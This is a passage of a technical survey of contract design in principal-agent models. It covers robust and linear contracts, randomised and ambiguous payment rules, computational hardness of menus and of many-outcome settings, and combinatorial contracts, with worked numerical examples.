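Linear contracts can do worse when the principal is uncertain about the agent's abilities. In *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection*, Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang (2020) assume that the principal knows the cost of each action but not how likely it is to produce each outcome. If the agent may be any of T types, the loss can reach a factor of order n log T, though it falls to order log(nT) when the costs are evenly spaced. In *Bayesian Agency* (2021), costs can also differ between types, and the loss can grow in proportion to the number of types even if the agent has only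 two actions.

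## What linear contracts guarantee when the agent's options are unknown

In the models so far, the principal can list what the agent might do, even when she is unsure what each action would cost. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) studies a principal who can't make a complete list. For example, a hospital group might know two ways for its provider to summarise records, while the provider knows twenty.

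Such a principal can judge a contract by its guarantee, the least she could earn on average in any situation consistent with what she knows. A contract is max-min optimal, or worst-case optimal, if no other contract has a higher guarantee.

### Carroll's guarantee

Carroll's argument has four premises:

- The principal knows some of the agent's actions, including their costs and outcome probabilities, and at least one of them has positive welfare.
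- The agent may have any other actions as well, and she puts no probabilities on what they might be.
- She judges each contract by its guarantee over every possible set of actions that includes the known ones.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, and payments are never negative.

Suppose she offers a share α and knows of an action with expected reward R and cost c. The agent can get αR − c from this action, so it will only choose another if that leaves it at least as much. Costs are never negative, so she must be paying the agent at least αR − c on average. For every 1 she pays, she keeps (1 − α)/α. Her average profit is therefore at least

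(1 − α)/α × (αR − c) = (1 − α)(R − c/α).

*Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* attributes the robustness of linear contracts to this fixed ratio, which means that an unknown action that benefits the agent must also benefit the principal. She can't guarantee herself more with the same share and known action, because the agent might have a zero-cost action whose expected reward is just above R − c/α.

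The guarantee expands to R + c − αR − c/α. It is highest at α = √(c/R), where it equals (√R − √c)². In the worked example, action 3 has R = 6 and c = 2, so its guarantee is about 1.07 at α ≈ 0.58. Action 2 gives exactly 1 at α = 1/2, so the principal bases the contract on action 3. Her worst case is a free action with an expected reward just above 2.54, which the agent would take, leaving her 42% of the reward.

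A share of 1/4 earns the principal 3 when the agent has only the three known actions, but it guarantees her nothing if the agent may have others. The share only just covers the cost of action 2, so the agent would switch to any free action that produced even a tiny reward.

### Why no other contract guarantees more

The contract (0, 0, 3) is optimal when the principal knows every action, but it guarantees her only 0.67 when she doesn't. The agent gets 0.5 from the known actions. It could get slightly more from a free action, unknown to her, that produced the best outcome just over one time in six and the worst outcome otherwise. She would then keep 4 about one time in six, which averages about 0.67.

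She can raise this guarantee by paying more. Under (0, 0, 3), she always keeps at least 4/3 of what she pays the agent, since she keeps 4 and pays 3 for the best outcome and pays nothing for the others. If she also pays 3/7 for the middle outcome, she keeps 4/7, which is also 4/3 of the payment. The agent can now get 5/7 from action 2 instead of 0.5, so any unknown action it prefers must give it an expected payment of at least 5/7. Her guarantee rises to 4/3 × 5/7 ≈ 0.95. The new contract is linear, with a share of 3/7.

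Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts*, give a short proof that this works for every contract:

1. Let U be the most the agent can get from the known actions under a contract t. Look for numbers λ ≥ 0 and μ such that r_j − t_j ≥ λt_j + μ for every outcome j. The agent's average pay is at least U, so the principal keeps at least λU + μ.
2. Finding the unknown action that is worst for her is a linear program. By duality, the best choice of λ and μ gives exactly the contract's guarantee.
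3. Raise every payment until the inequality in step 1 holds with equality, so that t_j = (r_j − μ)/(1 + λ). Higher payments can only increase U, so the guarantee does not fall.
4. The new contract pays a share 1/(1 + λ) of the reward plus a fixed fee. Removing the fee saves money without changing the agent's choice, and leaves a linear contract.

| Contract | Principal keeps if only the three known actions exist | Principal's guarantee if others may exist |
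|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 3) | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| Share of 1/4 | 3 | 0 |
| Share of 3/7 | 2.29 | 0.95 |
| Share of 1/2 | 3 | 1 |
| Share of 0.58 | 2.54 | 1.07 |

In this example, raising the share from 1/2 to 0.58 increases the guarantee by 0.07 but costs the principal 0.46 if there are no unknown actions. According to Dütting and colleagues, Carroll saw the model's main contribution as showing that a principal with very little information can still have a guarantee. He did not intend the model to be taken literally.

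The proof requires limited liability. Without it, the principal could sell the project to the agent for 4, as in the first section, and any unknown actions would only make the agent more willing to buy. If the agent is risk-averse, the best contract makes the agent's utility from pay linear in what the principal keeps, so pay need not be linear in the reward. Kambhampati and colleagues cite several related models in which the best single contract is not linear, so the result depends on how much the principal is prepared to rule out.

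Hurwicz and Shapiro gave an earlier worst-case argument for sharing the reward in fixed proportions. They assumed that the agent's cost rises with the square of its effort at an unknown rate, and judged each contract by the fraction of the highest welfare it secured.

### When the principal knows only averages

Dütting and colleagues make the second argument for linear contracts mentioned in the previous section. They assume that the principal knows the possible rewards and every action's cost and expected reward, but not how likely each reward is. For example, the hospital group might know what each model costs and how good its summaries are on average, but not how often it makes a serious mistake.

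A linear contract earns her the same whatever the probabilities, so the best share guarantees her 3 in the worked example. No other contract guarantees more. The known averages always allow for the case where every action produces either the lowest reward, which is 0, or the highest. The task then either succeeds or fails, and the previous section showed that some linear contract is optimal for such tasks. Any other contract earns at most as much as that contract in this case, so its guarantee can't be higher.

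The contract (0, 0, 3) illustrates the danger. In the earlier variant of the worked example where every reward is 0 or 7, this contract gives the agent 0.71 from action 2 and 0.57 from action 3. The agent therefore takes action 2, and the principal keeps 2.29 instead of 3.5.

The two approaches justify different shares. With known averages, shares of 1/4 and 1/2 both guarantee 3, but with unknown actions, a share of 1/4 guarantees nothing. A principal who wants a robust contract therefore has to decide what she is unsure about before setting the share. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) continues the second approach, with a principal who has only partial knowledge of the reward distribution.

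### Choosing the share at random

Carroll compared contracts that the principal offers with certainty. Kambhampati (2022) proved in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem* that the principal can raise her guarantee by choosing at random between two linear contracts, if the best fixed share is above zero. The agent sees which contract it has been given before it acts.

Suppose the principal flips a coin between shares of 0.58 and 0.5 in the worked example. The worst free action for her has an expected reward of about 2.54 under the larger share and 2 under the smaller one. If the agent has both actions, it will take the one with the higher expected reward under either share, since both are free. The worst-case expected reward is therefore still about 2.54, and half the time she pays a smaller share of it, so her guarantee rises from 1.07 to 1.17.

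Kambhampati and colleagues found the best way to randomise. If U(α) is the most the agent can get from the known actions with share α, the highest possible guarantee is the maximum of U(α)/(−ln(1 − α)). In the worked example, the maximum is about 1.83, at α ≈ 0.70. The principal draws a share between 0 and 0.70 with density proportional to 1/(1 − α), so larger shares are more likely. The agent's share exceeds 0.58, the best fixed share, about 28% of the time.

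This density works because the principal keeps a fraction 1 − α of the reward, which cancels the density's 1/(1 − α) factor. Her average profit is then proportional to the expected reward from the agent's chosen action, added up over all shares from 0 to 0.70. As the share rises, the agent's payoff grows at a rate equal to that expected reward, so the total is at least the agent's payoff at a share of 0.70. The known actions alone make this payoff at least 2.2. Dividing by −ln(0.3) ≈ 1.20 shows that the principal's average profit is at least 1.83.

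The gain can be proportionally much larger. If the only known action brings in 1 and costs 0.9, randomising raises the guarantee almost eightfold, from about 0.003 to 0.02. But randomising can also lower the actual profit. In the worked example, if there are no unknown actions, the random contract earns 1.83, while the fixed share of 0.58 would earn 2.54.

These results weaken the case for a single fixed share more than the case for linear contracts. Kambhampati and colleagues show that a principal who randomises over any finite list of contracts can replace each one with a linear contract, keeping the same probabilities, without weakening her guarantee. She therefore only needs to offer the agent a linear contract, although she may draw it at random from a continuous range.

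Randomising the agent's share helps the principal only if the agent's set of actions does not depend on which share is drawn. That assumption is reasonable if the principal is unsure which methods already exist. If the agent might develop new methods after learning its share, the worst case can differ for each share, and the principal does no better than with Carroll's fixed share.

### Leaving the payment rule open

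The principal is cautious in Carroll's model, while the agent is cautious in *Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman, Peretz and Samuelson, 2023). There, the principal announces several payment rules without saying which will apply, and the agent judges each action by the rule that would pay least for it.

Suppose a company has two products, and each sale is worth 20. A salesperson who learns both products, at a cost of 2, always makes exactly one sale, which is equally likely to be of either product. If he learns only one, at a cost of 1, he sells it with probability 3/4 and otherwise sells nothing. To get him to learn both, an ordinary contract has to pay 4 on average, for example through a 20% commission. The company could instead announce that it will pay 4 for selling one of the products and nothing for selling the other, without saying which. If he learns both, he gets 2 on average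 under either rule, which covers his cost. If he learns only one, he may have learned the product that pays nothing, so the company can get him to learn both for an average of 2 instead of 4.

The threat is credible only if every rule costs the principal the same on average, given the action the agent chooses. Otherwise the agent would expect her to apply the cheapest rule. The two rules here meet this condition. But an agent that can randomise can protect itself. The salesperson could flip a coin to decide which product to learn and get 1.5 on average under either rule, at a cost of 1, which is better than learning both and breaking even.

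This tactic does not work with linear contracts. Two different shares of the same expected reward cost the principal different amounts, so the agent would expect her to apply the smaller one. *Ambiguous Contracts* suggests that linear contracts may be attractive because they protect the agent from a principal who would exploit its caution. Adding a fixed fee can remove this protection. With an expected reward of 20, a 20% share costs the same as a 10% share plus a fee of 2. The 20% share pays less for actions with expected rewards below 20, and the 10% share plus the fee pays less for actions with expected rewards above 20, so together they can deter the agent from switching to either kind of action.

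The principal may need many rules to get the full benefit. With n actions, the best ambiguous contract uses at most n − 1 rules, each paying for a single outcome. *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (Dütting, Feldman and Rashti, 2025) proves that a principal limited to k rules can still earn at least 1/(n − k) of what she would earn without the limit. Even with n − 2 rules, one fewer than the maximum, she can lose half of those earnings. Each rule has to deter the agent from some group of other actions, and finding the best grouping is NP-hard even with two rules.

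### Agents that hide their options

Deng and Li (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts*, study a principal who doesn't know that her list of the agent's actions is incomplete, and so can't allow for the missing ones. She learns what the agent can do by watching it work, then offers the contract that would be optimal if she had seen everything. The agent can therefore influence its pay by choosing what to show her. For example, a software developer might hide a faster way of working while a project is being priced. To keep its other actions hidden, the agent must continue to produce the outcomes she expects.

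If the principal can't verify costs, the agent can take all the welfare. In the worked example, the agent could pretend that action 3 costs it 5.9 and do nothing unless the expected payment covers that. The principal would then pay 5.9 on average for a reward of 6, which leaves her with 0.1. The agent's real cost is 2, so it keeps 3.9. Carroll's formula would leave her with even less, because with R = 6 and c = 5.9 it recommends giving the agent more than 99% of the reward. A later section covers payment rules designed for unknown costs.

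If the principal can verify costs, the agent has to incur any cost it shows her, but it can still hide actions, randomise between them or waste effort. Deng and Li work out the agent's best strategy when the principal uses linear contracts. In the worked example, the agent shows her a range of effort levels whose costs rise so steeply that she can't earn more than about 1.66 from any of them. She offers the agent a share of about 72%, and the work yields the full expected reward of 6, but the agent spends 2.69 on work that could have cost 2, so each party ends up with 1.66. If she had known all the agent's options and offered a half share, she would have kept 3 and the agent 1.

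The agent can always secure at least 1/e (about 37%) of the highest possible welfare, even if the principal can use non-linear contracts. With linear contracts, the agent gets exactly this fraction when its only option besides doing nothing is a single productive action. The principal also gets 37%, and the agent wastes the remaining 26% on unnecessary costs. If the principal had known the agent's options, she would have kept all the welfare.

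The principal has no such fixed minimum. If the highest expected reward is L times the lowest nonzero one, a linear contract guarantees her at least about 0.23/(1 + ln L) of the highest welfare, or about 3% when L = 1,000. Her actual share can shrink towards zero as L grows, but no faster than this logarithmic rate. The bound resembles the one in the previous section for a principal who knows every action.

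## Hardness from many outcomes and from private types

The linear programs for the optimal contract are fast to solve if the principal can list every outcome and knows the agent's type. If either condition fails, the calculation can grow exponentially, even with one agent and a few actions.

### Outcomes made of many features

Suppose the hospital group's reviewer checks each summary for 30 features, such as a correct list of allergies. Every combination of features is a separate outcome, so there are 2^30, or about a billion. *The Complexity of Contracts* studies settings like this one, with m features whose values to the principal add up. Each feature appears independently of the others, with a probability that depends on the agent's action. With three models to choose from, 90 probabilities determine how likely every outcome is under each model, but the linear program has an unknown payment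 for each of the billion outcomes.

Some optimal contract still has at most n − 1 positive payments, so it has a short description, but finding which outcomes to pay for is hard. The dual program has only n − 1 unknowns, one weight for each rival action, but a constraint for every outcome. The ellipsoid method can solve it without listing the constraints if another procedure can find a violated one. Here, that procedure has to find the outcome with the highest likelihood ratio between the wanted action and a weighted mixture of its rivals.

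With two actions, the agent has only one alternative to the action the principal wants, so the procedure can decide feature by feature. If the good model gets each feature right 90% of the time and the cheap one 60%, the best evidence for the good model is a perfect summary. The good model produces one about 4% of the time, and the cheap model about once in 4.5 million attempts. If the good model costs 1 to run and the cheap one is free, the principal can pay 23.6 for a perfect summary and nothing otherwise. On average she pays barely more than the agent's cost.

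With three or more actions, finding the optimal contract is NP-hard. A mixture of two rival models does not treat the features independently, even if each model does. For example, if one model gets every feature right and the other gets every feature wrong, an even mixture gets each feature right half the time, but the features are always all right or all wrong. The procedure can then no longer evaluate one feature at a time.

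This hardness matters little when the number of actions is fixed. *The Complexity of Contracts* gives an algorithm that groups outcomes by their approximate probability under each action, which is enough to find the best outcome approximately. If the agent will accept an action within δ of its best, the resulting contract earns the principal at least as much as the exact optimum. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in m and 1/δ. If the agent insists on its best response, the principal can add a small share of her profit to every payment, as in the earlier method for uncertain costs. When δ = 0.0001 and rewards are scaled so that no action brings in more than 1 on average, she then loses at most 1% of her profit plus 0.0099.

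### Many outcomes and many actions

If the number of actions can also grow, no fast algorithm can guarantee the principal any fixed fraction of the optimum, unless P = NP. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the standard problem of deciding whether some assignment of true-or-false variables satisfies every clause in a list. An example of a clause is "x is true, or y is false, or z is true".

The proof turns each variable into a feature and each clause into a way of shirking. Under a given shirking action, a feature never appears if its variable is unnegated in that action's clause, always appears if the variable is negated there, and otherwise appears half the time. A shirking action therefore cannot produce an outcome that satisfies its own clause. If the agent works, each of these features appears half the time. They are worth nothing to the principal and serve only as evidence of what the agent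 did. Her reward comes from one extra feature, worth 10 for example, which always appears if the agent works and appears 10% of the time if it shirks. Work costs the agent 8.1 and shirking is free.

If some assignment satisfies every clause, the matching outcome proves that the agent worked. The principal can pay for that outcome alone and keep the full welfare of 1.9 from work. If instead no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses, a shirking action whose clause is unsatisfied produces the matching outcome eight times as often as work does, because it fixes three features that work leaves to chance. With an eighth of the clauses unsatisfied, the outcome's average probability over all the shirking actions is about the same as its probability under work, so the principal can learn almost nothing from these features about whether the agent worked. To get the agent to work, she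 has to pay about 9 for the extra feature, which leaves her about 1.

An algorithm that could distinguish 1.9 from 1 could therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula, which Johan Håstad proved to be NP-hard in 2001. Longer chains of actions, similar to those in the equal-revenue setting, widen the gap to any constant factor.

Even if the agent tolerates losing 1/400 of the highest expected reward, it is NP-hard to find a contract that guarantees more than 65% of the optimum. A larger tolerance helps because of the guarantee for linear contracts mentioned earlier, which is about 6% of the highest welfare if the agent tolerates losing a tenth of the highest expected reward. The principal could also set a separate payment for each feature. A fast algorithm finds the best contract of this kind, but in the worst case that contract earns only 1/n of the optimum.

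The hard cases are also rather artificial. With 30 variables, the hard-to-find contract pays about 8.7 billion for an outcome that occurs once in a billion attempts. A principal who would never offer such a contract loses less from the hardness than the theorem suggests.

Even if P = NP, a principal who doesn't know the probabilities and can only sample the outcomes of each action may need many samples to find a good contract. *The Complexity of Contracts* gives an example with two products that rarely sell. Effort makes one of them sell more often, but the principal doesn't know which. She should pay only for sales of that product, but she can't identify it until she has seen some sales. If the rarest outcome has a probability of one in a trillion, she may need more than 300,000 samples to be 95% sure of getting within a factor of 1.15 of the optimum.

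### What the hardness results assume

The NP-hardness results in this section rule out fast algorithms only if P ≠ NP, which is still unproven. None of them relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption about how many steps 3-SAT requires.

### Menus for agents with private types

Now suppose there are few outcomes, but the agent may be one of T types, each with its own costs and outcome probabilities. The principal knows how common each type is but not which one she faces. She can offer a single contract to everyone or a menu with one contract intended for each type. The agent picks a contract from the menu and then chooses its action. The menu is incentive compatible if no type would gain by picking a contract intended for another.

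The action-by-action method now has to consider every way of assigning actions to types. With five actions and 20 types there are 5^20 assignments, or about 95 trillion, and each needs its own linear program. Guruganesh and colleagues proved that even with five actions, there is a positive constant ε for which it is NP-hard to find a contract, or a menu, worth at least 1 − ε times the best one.

A single contract is easier to find when there are few outcomes, because the principal chooses only a few payments, but a menu needs a separate set of payments for each type. *Designing Menus of Contracts Efficiently* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2022) proved that, even with only four outcomes and a fixed number of actions, no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best menu's value unless P = NP.

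The proof starts from a network of points and links. Each point becomes a type, and linked types can imitate each other. If the principal offers two linked types contracts that induce productive work, she has to overpay at least one, so she can make a good profit from only one. The types that earn her a good profit therefore have no links between them. Finding a large set of unlinked points is NP-hard even approximately, and even when no point has more than a fixed number of links.

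With two outcomes the problem disappears, because some single contract earns as much as the best menu. Castiglioni and colleagues left the case of three outcomes open. The most that a menu can gain over a single contract is also unknown in general. Guruganesh and colleagues found a case where the best menu earns twice as much as the best single contract, but the upper bound they proved on this ratio is of order n log T.

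### Why lotteries make menus easier

Castiglioni and colleagues found that the principal can avoid this hardness by offering lotteries over contracts. The agent reports its type, the principal draws a contract from the lottery for that type, and the agent sees the contract before it acts. In one of their examples, with all amounts multiplied by four, the agent has one of three equally likely types. Outcome A is worth 4 to the principal, B 3, and C and D nothing.

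| Type | Can produce for free | Can produce at a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A or C | – |
| 2 | A, B or D | – |
| 3 | C | B |

To get B from type 3, the principal has to pay 1. Type 2 could then pose as type 3 and collect the 1 at no cost, so she has to let type 2 earn 1 as well. If she pays type 2 for producing A, type 1 will claim the same payment. If she lets type 2 produce B instead, she loses A, which is worth more. No menu of fixed contracts earns her more than 8/3 on average, which she gets by paying nothing and forgoing B from type 3.

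With a lottery, the principal can pay type 2 without attracting type 1. Nine times out of ten, type 2 draws a contract that pays nothing, and it produces A. Otherwise it draws a contract that pays 10 for D, which neither of the other types can produce. Type 2 earns 1 on average, so it has no reason to pose as type 3. The principal averages about 2.87. If she instead offers a 1% chance of a contract that pays 100 for D, she averages about 2.99. She can get as close to 3 as she likes but never reach it, so there is no best menu.

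Lotteries also make the calculation easier because the principal can mix two menus. If she flips a coin to choose between two incentive-compatible menus, each type's expected payoff from any report is the average of its payoffs under the two, so honest reporting is still best. Her expected profit is also the average of her profits under the two menus. If she instead averaged the payments in two fixed contracts, the agent might switch to a different action.

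The design problem becomes a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities of the candidate contracts. There are exponentially many candidates, but only one constraint for each pair of types, plus one for each type requiring its probabilities to add up to 1. The ellipsoid method can again solve the dual. Checking for a violated constraint now means finding one contract for one type at a time, which can be done quickly. For any ε > 0, the algorithm finds a menu within ε of the highest possible value.

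| What the principal offers | Few types | Many types, four outcomes | Many types and outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear contract | the best one | the best one | the best one |
| One general contract | the best one | the best one | not arbitrarily close to the best |
| Menu of fixed contracts | the best one | no fixed fraction of the best | no fixed fraction of the best |
| Menu of lotteries | within any ε | within any ε | within any ε |

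The table lists what a fast algorithm can guarantee relative to the best offer of the same kind, assuming P ≠ NP. The result in the last row depends on the agent not minding risk and trusting the principal to draw the lottery fairly. As the example shows, the lotteries may also include very large prizes with tiny probabilities.

### When the type is a single number

In auctions, design is much easier when each bidder's private information is a single number, such as its value for the item. Researchers hoped the same would be true of contracts. The natural test was the model of Alon and colleagues, in which all types have the same actions and differ only in their cost per unit of effort. In this model, a fast algorithm finds the best menu of fixed contracts when the number of actions is fixed, whereas the general problem is hard with five actions.

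A reduction that Castiglioni and several co-authors published in 2025 ended most of that hope. *Single-dimensional Contract Design* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2025) describes it as converting any problem with general types into one where only the unit cost varies. In the new problem, costs and expected rewards shrink exponentially from one type's actions to the next, which gives each type an incentive to choose its own actions over those intended for the others. The conversion almost preserves the fraction of the optimum that a contract earns. A fast algorithm that guaranteed some fraction in the one-number model would therefore guarantee almost the same fraction in the general model, where such guarantees are NP-hard.

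The reduction doesn't rule out a small absolute loss, because the principal's best possible profit in the problems it produces is exponentially small, and she loses almost nothing by offering no pay. Bernasconi and colleagues show that when rewards are at most 1, an algorithm can get within any fixed ε of the best contract's profit in polynomial time. It sorts the possible unit costs into k narrow groups, treats each group as one type, and makes the resulting contract robust to small errors in the cost. Unless P = NP, no such algorithm exists for general types, because two types may have nothing in common.

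This method is still slow if the principal wants a precise answer. The number of groups grows as ε shrinks, and the number of steps grows exponentially with the number of groups. With 20 actions and ten groups, there are about ten trillion ways to assign an action to each group. Bernasconi and colleagues also prove that no algorithm for this model runs in time polynomial in both the size of the problem and 1/ε, unless P = NP.

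### Agents that compete for the job

A principal who faces several agents can also let them bid. *Auctions with Contract Design* (Bu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a platform that sells an advertising slot. Each advertiser privately knows how much it would gain from the slot, and decides how much to spend on its ad before the auction. The winner pays the auction price and later receives a reward of t for each unit of quality the platform observes. The losers get back nothing of what they spent on their ads.

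Suppose there are ten advertisers, with types spread evenly between 0 and 1. A better ad costs 0.5 to make, raises quality by 1 and raises the advertiser's value for the slot by its type θ. The platform also gains 1 from each unit of quality, and it can pay the winner a reward t for having a better ad. Advertisers make the better ad only if their type is above a threshold. An advertiser at the threshold wins only if the other nine have lower types, which happens with probability θ^9, so the threshold satisfies θ^9(θ + t) = 0.5. Without a reward, the threshold is 0.933, and the winner has a better ad half the time. With t = 1, the threshold falls to 0.864, and the winner has a better ad 77% of the time. In a second-price auction, the platform then earns about 0.14 more on average after paying the reward.

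Bu and colleagues prove that as the number of bidders grows, the best reward rate approaches the platform's value for quality, which is 1 here. Advertisers bid more for the slot because they expect the reward, so the platform recovers much of the reward through the price. This resembles selling the project to the agent, as in the first section, except that competition sets the price. The platform can do this because the advertisers pay it, so limited liability does not apply.

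The result is about revenue in equilibrium and includes nothing like the hardness theorems above. It also assumes that the advertisers' types come from the same distribution and that all advertisers follow the same strategy. Bu and colleagues show that there can also be equilibria in which identical advertisers use different thresholds.

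## One agent with many combinable actions

In the models so far, the agent picks one action from a list. Many jobs instead consist of steps that the agent can combine freely. A provider that summarises medical records could run a better model, check each summary against the record, have a second model look for omissions, or do any combination of these. *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) models such jobs. The agent chooses any subset S of n actions. The project then succeeds with probability f(S), and the agent incurs a cost c(S), the sum of the costs c_i of the actions in S. Success is worth 1 to the principal and failure is worth nothing. For tasks of this kind, the principal loses nothing by using a linear contract, so she pays the agent a share α on success. The agent chooses S to maximise αf(S) − c(S), and the principal keeps (1 − α)f(S) on average.

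Treating every subset of actions as a single action would turn this back into the basic model, but with 2^n actions. The agent has to find the best subset for whatever share α it is offered. The principal has to choose α, and the agent's chosen subset may change many times as α rises.

Neither problem is hard if the actions contribute independently. Suppose the better model adds 0.4 to the probability of success and costs 0.04, the check adds 0.3 and costs 0.09, and the search for omissions adds 0.2 and costs 0.12. The agent takes an action whenever α times its contribution is at least its cost, regardless of its other actions. It therefore starts using the better model when its share α reaches 0.1, adds the check at 0.3, and adds the search at 0.6.

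| Share α | Agent's actions | Chance of success | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | better model | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| 0.3 | better model, check | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 0.6 | all three | 0.9 | 0.36 |

The best share is 0.3. The search for omissions would create welfare of 0.08, but the principal would have to double the agent's share of the whole reward to get the agent to do it.

### The agent as a shopper

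Dividing the agent's payoff by α gives f(S) − Σ c_i/α, where the sum is over the actions in S. This is the payoff of a shopper who values a basket S at f(S) and pays c_i/α for each item i. When the share α is 0.3, the prices in the example are 0.13, 0.3 and 0.4. The shopper buys the first item, is indifferent about the second and does not buy the third. Raising α lowers all the prices by the same proportion.

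When actions overlap or reinforce each other, writing down f can take 2^n numbers, so researchers count an algorithm's queries to f. A value query returns f(S) for one set S. A demand query takes a price for each action and returns the set that maximises f(S) minus the total price. If the prices are c_i/α, this set is the agent's best response.

*Combinatorial Contract Design* (Feldman, 2025) describes a method that Eisner and Severance devised in 1976 for finding every switching point with such queries. The principal first finds the sets the agent would choose at shares of 0 and 1. If they differ, she computes the share at which the agent would be indifferent between them and makes another query there. If no other set is better for the agent at that share, it is the only switching point in the interval. Otherwise, she splits the interval at that share and repeats the search in each part.

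In the example, the agent would be indifferent between doing nothing and doing everything at a share of 0.25/0.9, or about 0.28. At that share it prefers the better model alone, so the search continues separately below and above 0.28. It finds all three switching points after seven queries, and in general k switching points take 2k + 1 queries. The principal then picks the switching point that leaves her the most. This method is fast if there are few switching points and demand queries are easy to answer, but not if either condition fails.

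### Gross substitutes

Both conditions hold for a class of functions that economists call gross substitutes. For these functions, raising the prices of some items never makes the shopper drop an item whose price has stayed the same. An example from Feldman's survey can describe a provider that has two ways to check its summaries and can also use a better model. A quick check gives a 0.25 chance of success and a full check gives 0.5, but both together give only 0.55 because they mostly catch the same errors. The better model adds 0.25 to the chance of success, whichever checks the provider runs. The quick check costs 0.0125, the full check 0.0375 and the better model 0.125.

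| Share α | Agent's actions | Chance of success | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | quick check | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| 0.1 | full check | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | both checks | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | both checks, better model | 0.8 | 0.40 |

The agent drops the quick check at a share of 0.1 and takes it up again at 0.25, so there can be more switching points than actions. Dütting and colleagues proved that with n actions there are at most n(n + 1)/2 switching points. If there are no ties, which a tiny change in the costs can ensure, each switch either adds one action or replaces an action with a costlier one. Suppose we rank the actions from 1 for the cheapest to n for the costliest. Each switch then raises the sum of the ranks in the agent's set by at least 1, and that sum can't exceed 1 + 2 + … + n, which is n(n + 1)/2. In the table, the sum goes from 1 to 2, 3 and 6. With 20 actions,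 there are at most 210 switching points, although there are more than a million sets.

Demand queries are easy for gross substitutes functions because a greedy rule answers them. The shopper keeps adding the item with the largest gain after subtracting its price, and stops when no item has a positive gain. Gross substitutes functions are the only ones for which this rule finds the best set at all prices.

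The greedy rule can fail. Suppose two small tasks each give a 0.3 chance of success and 0.5 together, while a large task gives 0.6 whether or not the small ones are also done. The small tasks cost 0.05 each and the large one costs 0.175. Dividing these costs by a share of one half gives prices of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.35. The greedy rule takes the large task, for a gain of 0.25, and stops, although the two small tasks together would have gained 0.3. If the price of one small task rises to 0.2, the best choice becomes the large task alone, so the agent drops the other small task even though its price hasn't changed.

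### Actions that reinforce each other

Some actions are worth more together. Suppose either of two actions alone gives a 0.1 chance of success, both together give 0.6, and each costs 0.05. The agent switches from neither action to both at a share of 1/6, and the principal keeps 0.5 in expectation. A function is supermodular if each action adds at least as much when the agent already takes more of the others. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (2023) gives a fast algorithm for such functions. As the share rises, the agent never drops an action, so there are at most n switching points. The demand query is equivalent to minimising a submodular function, which a standard algorithm does in polynomial time.

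Feldman and Yashin (2025) extended the gross substitutes result to a larger class called ultra functions. For these, the greedy rule finds the best set of each size if it keeps adding actions even after a gain turns negative. The agent then compares these n sets with taking no action. In the example with two reinforcing actions, each action's price is 0.2 at a share of 1/4. The first action alone loses 0.1, but the pair gains 0.2, so an agent using this rule finds the pair. The number of switching points is still at most of order n².

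Each of these results needed its own proof until *Combinatorial Contracts Through Demand Types* (Baldwin, Dütting and colleagues, 2026) explained them all geometrically. With n actions, every list of prices is a point in n-dimensional space, which divides into regions according to which set the shopper buys. As α rises, the prices move in a straight line towards the costs, and the agent switches sets whenever the line enters a new region. The direction of each boundary shows which actions the agent adds or drops in crossing it. Baldwin and colleagues define a class called All Substitutes and Complements, in which any two actions may replace each other and any group may reinforce each other, and prove that for functions in this class the line passes through at most order n² regions. The class contains all gross substitutes, supermodular and ultra functions, and they conjecture that, under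 mild conditions, no larger class has a polynomial bound.

They also show how to answer demand queries using only value queries, if there is a known and short enough list of the possible changes at a boundary. The algorithm starts with prices so high that the shopper buys nothing, then moves one price at a time to its target. Each move changes the basket at most once, so the algorithm only has to try the changes on the list. Together with the bound on regions, this gives fast algorithms for some new cases. In one, the actions form two groups, with substitutes inside each group and complements across them, as with alternative models and alternative checking tools. For the full class, the bound on switching points gives a fast algorithm only if the principal can also answer demand queries.

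### Why submodular rewards are hard

A function is submodular if each action adds less the more actions the agent already takes. All gross substitutes functions are submodular, but the example with the large task is submodular without being gross substitutes. Dütting and colleagues constructed a submodular function for which every set of actions except the empty one becomes the agent's choice at some switching point, so there are 2^n − 1 switching points, too many to list. They also proved that no fast method of any kind can find the best share unless P = NP. The proof is based on the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up exactly to a target.

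Suppose the actions' contributions to the probability of success add up, to a maximum of 1, and each action costs 1% of its contribution. If the contributions are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, a share of 1% gets the agent to take the first and third, which add up to exactly 1, and the principal keeps 0.99. If they are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, no combination adds up to exactly 1. A share of 1% then achieves a probability of at most 0.9, which leaves the principal 0.891. To make success certain, she needs the agent to take the second and third actions, which add up to 1.1. This requires a share of 2% and leaves her 0.98. The best share is therefore 1% only if some combination adds up to exactly 1, and determining whether one exists is NP-hard when there are many contributions with many digits.

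In this example the principal could pay 2% in both cases and never lose more than 0.01. *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts* (2023) shows that she can lose much more in other problems. Unless P = NP, no fast algorithm that uses only value queries can guarantee any fixed fraction of the optimum for submodular rewards. The proof uses actions that each cover part of a job, with overlaps counted once. It is NP-hard to tell whether a few actions can cover the whole job or a much larger number are needed even to come close. The proof then adds an action that the agent takes only when his share is high, which makes the best share low in the first case and high in the second.

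In both proofs, the agent's own problem is hard. That left open whether the principal's problem would become easy if someone answered demand queries for her. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *The Query Complexity of Contracts*, proved that it would not. They built a submodular function with 2^n − 1 switching points that all leave the principal the same amount. With two actions that cost 1 and 2, for example, the expected rewards are 1 for doing nothing, 2.62 for the first action, 3.96 for the second and 5.19 for both. The switches come at shares of 0.62, 0.75 and 0.81, and the principal keeps 1 each time. (Dividing all the rewards and costs by a constant turns the rewards into probabilities.)

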